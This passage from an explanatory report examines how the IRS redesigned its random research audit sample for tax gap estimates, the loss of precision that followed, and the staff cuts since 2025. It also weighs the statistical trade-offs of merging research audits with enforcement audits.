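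- The first has 1,500 returns from across the population. The IRS groups returns by how much they might reveal about kinds of misreporting that are new or that it has not seen recently, then selects at random from each group. Every return has some chance of selection.
- The second has 2,500 of the remaining returns, chosen because an audit is likely to change the tax by a large amount.

This design is closer to two linked samples than to a single sample that serves both purposes. If the IRS selects the second group purely by rank, each return in that group can represent only itself, and the estimate for all other returns depends on the first 1,500.

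IRS officials told GAO that smaller samples will make the tax gap estimate less certain. If precision depended only on the number of audits, going from 13,742 to 1,500 would raise the standard error from 5.5% to about 17%. Better selection might offset some of that loss, and the IRS could combine several years of audits.

Estimates for particular groups may lose more precision. The research sample once included more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, but the redesigned sample has included fewer than 500. For a rate near one half, such as the share of these returns that an audit would leave unchanged, the 95% margin of error grows from about 2 percentage points to more than 4.

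The IRS stopped using the traditional method after tax year 2019, before it had evaluated the new one. GAO also found that the finished documents did not explain how to split the data before running the models, and that a draft did not explain how the IRS had set the risk levels. Officials said they had not completed the documentation because the redesign was still a pilot, although they had already decided to use it for future samples.

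Their proposed tests were the share of audits that changed nothing and the average tax change. Both show how well a sample catches misreporting, but not how well it measures misreporting across the population. To test that, the IRS could compare the two methods' estimates for 2019, when it used both. One year might not be enough, because by the same rough calculation, the difference between estimates from 4,000 traditional and 1,500 new audits would have a 95% margin of error of almost 40%.

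### Evaluation and staff cuts since 2024

According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS finished most of the missing documentation by August 2025. It wrote an evaluation plan in October 2024, but GAO considers the related recommendation only partly addressed because the IRS was still developing one part of the evaluation. In May 2025, IRS officials said they had paused work on a process for validating the models because of other priorities.

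The latest published tax gap figures still rely on the old design. In October 2024, the IRS (2024) projected a gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022. The projection draws on audits for tax years 2014 to 2016, adjusted to reflect 2022 filing patterns, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The IRS had planned an update for autumn 2025 but had not published it by 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The $606 billion in that title excludes tax that the IRS expects to collect eventually. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has told Congress that he is reviewing the data and methods. Johnson accepts that a review may be justified but argues that it should not delay publication.

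Staff cuts have made the evaluation harder. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that between January and May 2025 the IRS research division lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff, including over a dozen who had supported research on new methods. About a third of the revenue agents, who carry out many of the research audits, also left the agency, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*.

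Enforcement audits declined too. Taxgirl (2026) reports that the division for small businesses and self-employed people paused new audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September. Across the IRS, new individual audits fell by 30% from fiscal year 2024 to 2025, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. Officials told GAO that fewer audits may leave too little data to train or retrain models.

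The IRS was not making full use of its enforcement results even before these cuts took effect. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), examined models that help choose enforcement audits. The models learned from current returns instead of past audit results, and the IRS had no process for checking whether they performed better than earlier methods.

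### Adding enforcement audits to the estimate

The IRS has considered merging the two programmes differently, by combining their results while still selecting cases separately. This is difficult because the enforcement programme does not select returns at random, so their inclusion probabilities are unknown.

Researchers at the IRS and the survey company Westat estimated those probabilities from the information on each return. The estimates ranged from 0.004% to about 23%. Weighting by these estimates removes the selection bias only if that information fully determines a return's chance of an enforcement audit.

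Their most cautious method avoids most of that assumption by letting each enforcement audit represent only itself, while the research audits represent everyone else. Adding about 800,000 enforcement audits this way provided only as much information as 100 to 200 more research audits would have, because the enforcement audits covered less than 1% of returns.

Some methods go further and use enforcement audits to represent other returns too. In one stratum of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit and had business income, the research audits alone gave an average of $12,456 (standard error $3,716) among returns where an audit increased the tax. Two estimates that combined research and enforcement audits were $15,257 (standard error $1,021) and $12,224 (standard error $624). These differ by about $3,000, far more than their standard errors suggest, so at least one is probably substantially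 biased.

A separate IRS team trained models on research and enforcement audits and tested them on research audits for 2015. For the larger of two groups that claimed the credit, adding enforcement audits increased the error in the predicted average tax change from 1% to 5%. For the smaller group, which had only 943 research audits for training, it reduced the error from 23% to 11%. That improvement is uncertain because the 2015 research sample had only 169 returns in that group. The team concluded that simple corrections for selection bias may not be enough and that the IRS still needs a representative sample.

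### The argument over one sample or two

One reason to use the same audits for both catching and measuring errors is that it could burden fewer people who have done nothing wrong. In Henderson and colleagues' test, more than half of the random audits found almost nothing to change, compared with about 38% under Adaptive Bin Sampling. Merging would also let the IRS learn more from each audit. It becomes more attractive as budgets shrink, because a research sample of fixed size then takes up a larger share of all audits.

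A single sample that serves both purposes can still include random selection. Shaw, in *Machine Learning May Improve Audit Efficiency, Study Finds*, reports that Nina Olson, a former National Taxpayer Advocate, asked Henderson why the IRS would still need random audits if a model could choose better ones. He replied that a model trained only on the cases it selected could keep returning to the same areas and miss problems elsewhere.

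Alan Plumley of the IRS research division thought the work could help balance revenue and measurement, but he objected that the IRS needs unbiased estimates for individual lines of the tax return more than it needs one for the total. A sample designed around the total may include too few cases for some lines. Because audits vary widely in cost, he also argued for choosing them by revenue relative to cost. He suggested that adding random audits might be cheaper than fixing the enforcement programme's audit selection and data. Henderson agreed that cost matters but warned that focusing on it could lead the IRS to stop auditing some income groups even though people in those groups misreport.

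The difference in depth between the two kinds of audit is a reason to keep their samples separate. Estimating all misreporting requires a full examination of each sampled return, while enforcement auditors can save time by checking only the suspicious items. A combined sample would have to give every case the full examination or correct for what the narrower audits missed. This objection to combining the samples is weaker for automated decisions if reviewers do the same work on every case, whatever the reason for choosing it.

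The running example shows that merging the two samples may gain little when errors are rare. Suppose an auditor uses 1,000 reviews for measurement, following Neyman allocation, and another 1,000 to catch errors in the high band. The auditor finds about 222 errors in total, and the measurement reviews alone give a standard error of 0.188 percentage points. With a single sample of 677, 259 and 1,064 reviews in the low, middle and high bands, the auditor finds as many errors and the standard error is 0.182 points. The improvement is small because most of the uncertainty comes from the low band, which the error-catching reviews don't cover. Merging could help more with tax audits, because high-scoring returns can account for much of the money at stake.

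The auditor can get almost all of this improvement without merging the teams. If the second team picks its 1,000 cases at random from the high band and records each case's chance of selection, the auditor can combine both sets of reviews in one weighted estimate. If the second team picks the highest-scoring cases instead, the auditor can add up the errors it finds, counting each once, and add an estimate of the errors among the remaining decisions from the measurement sample.
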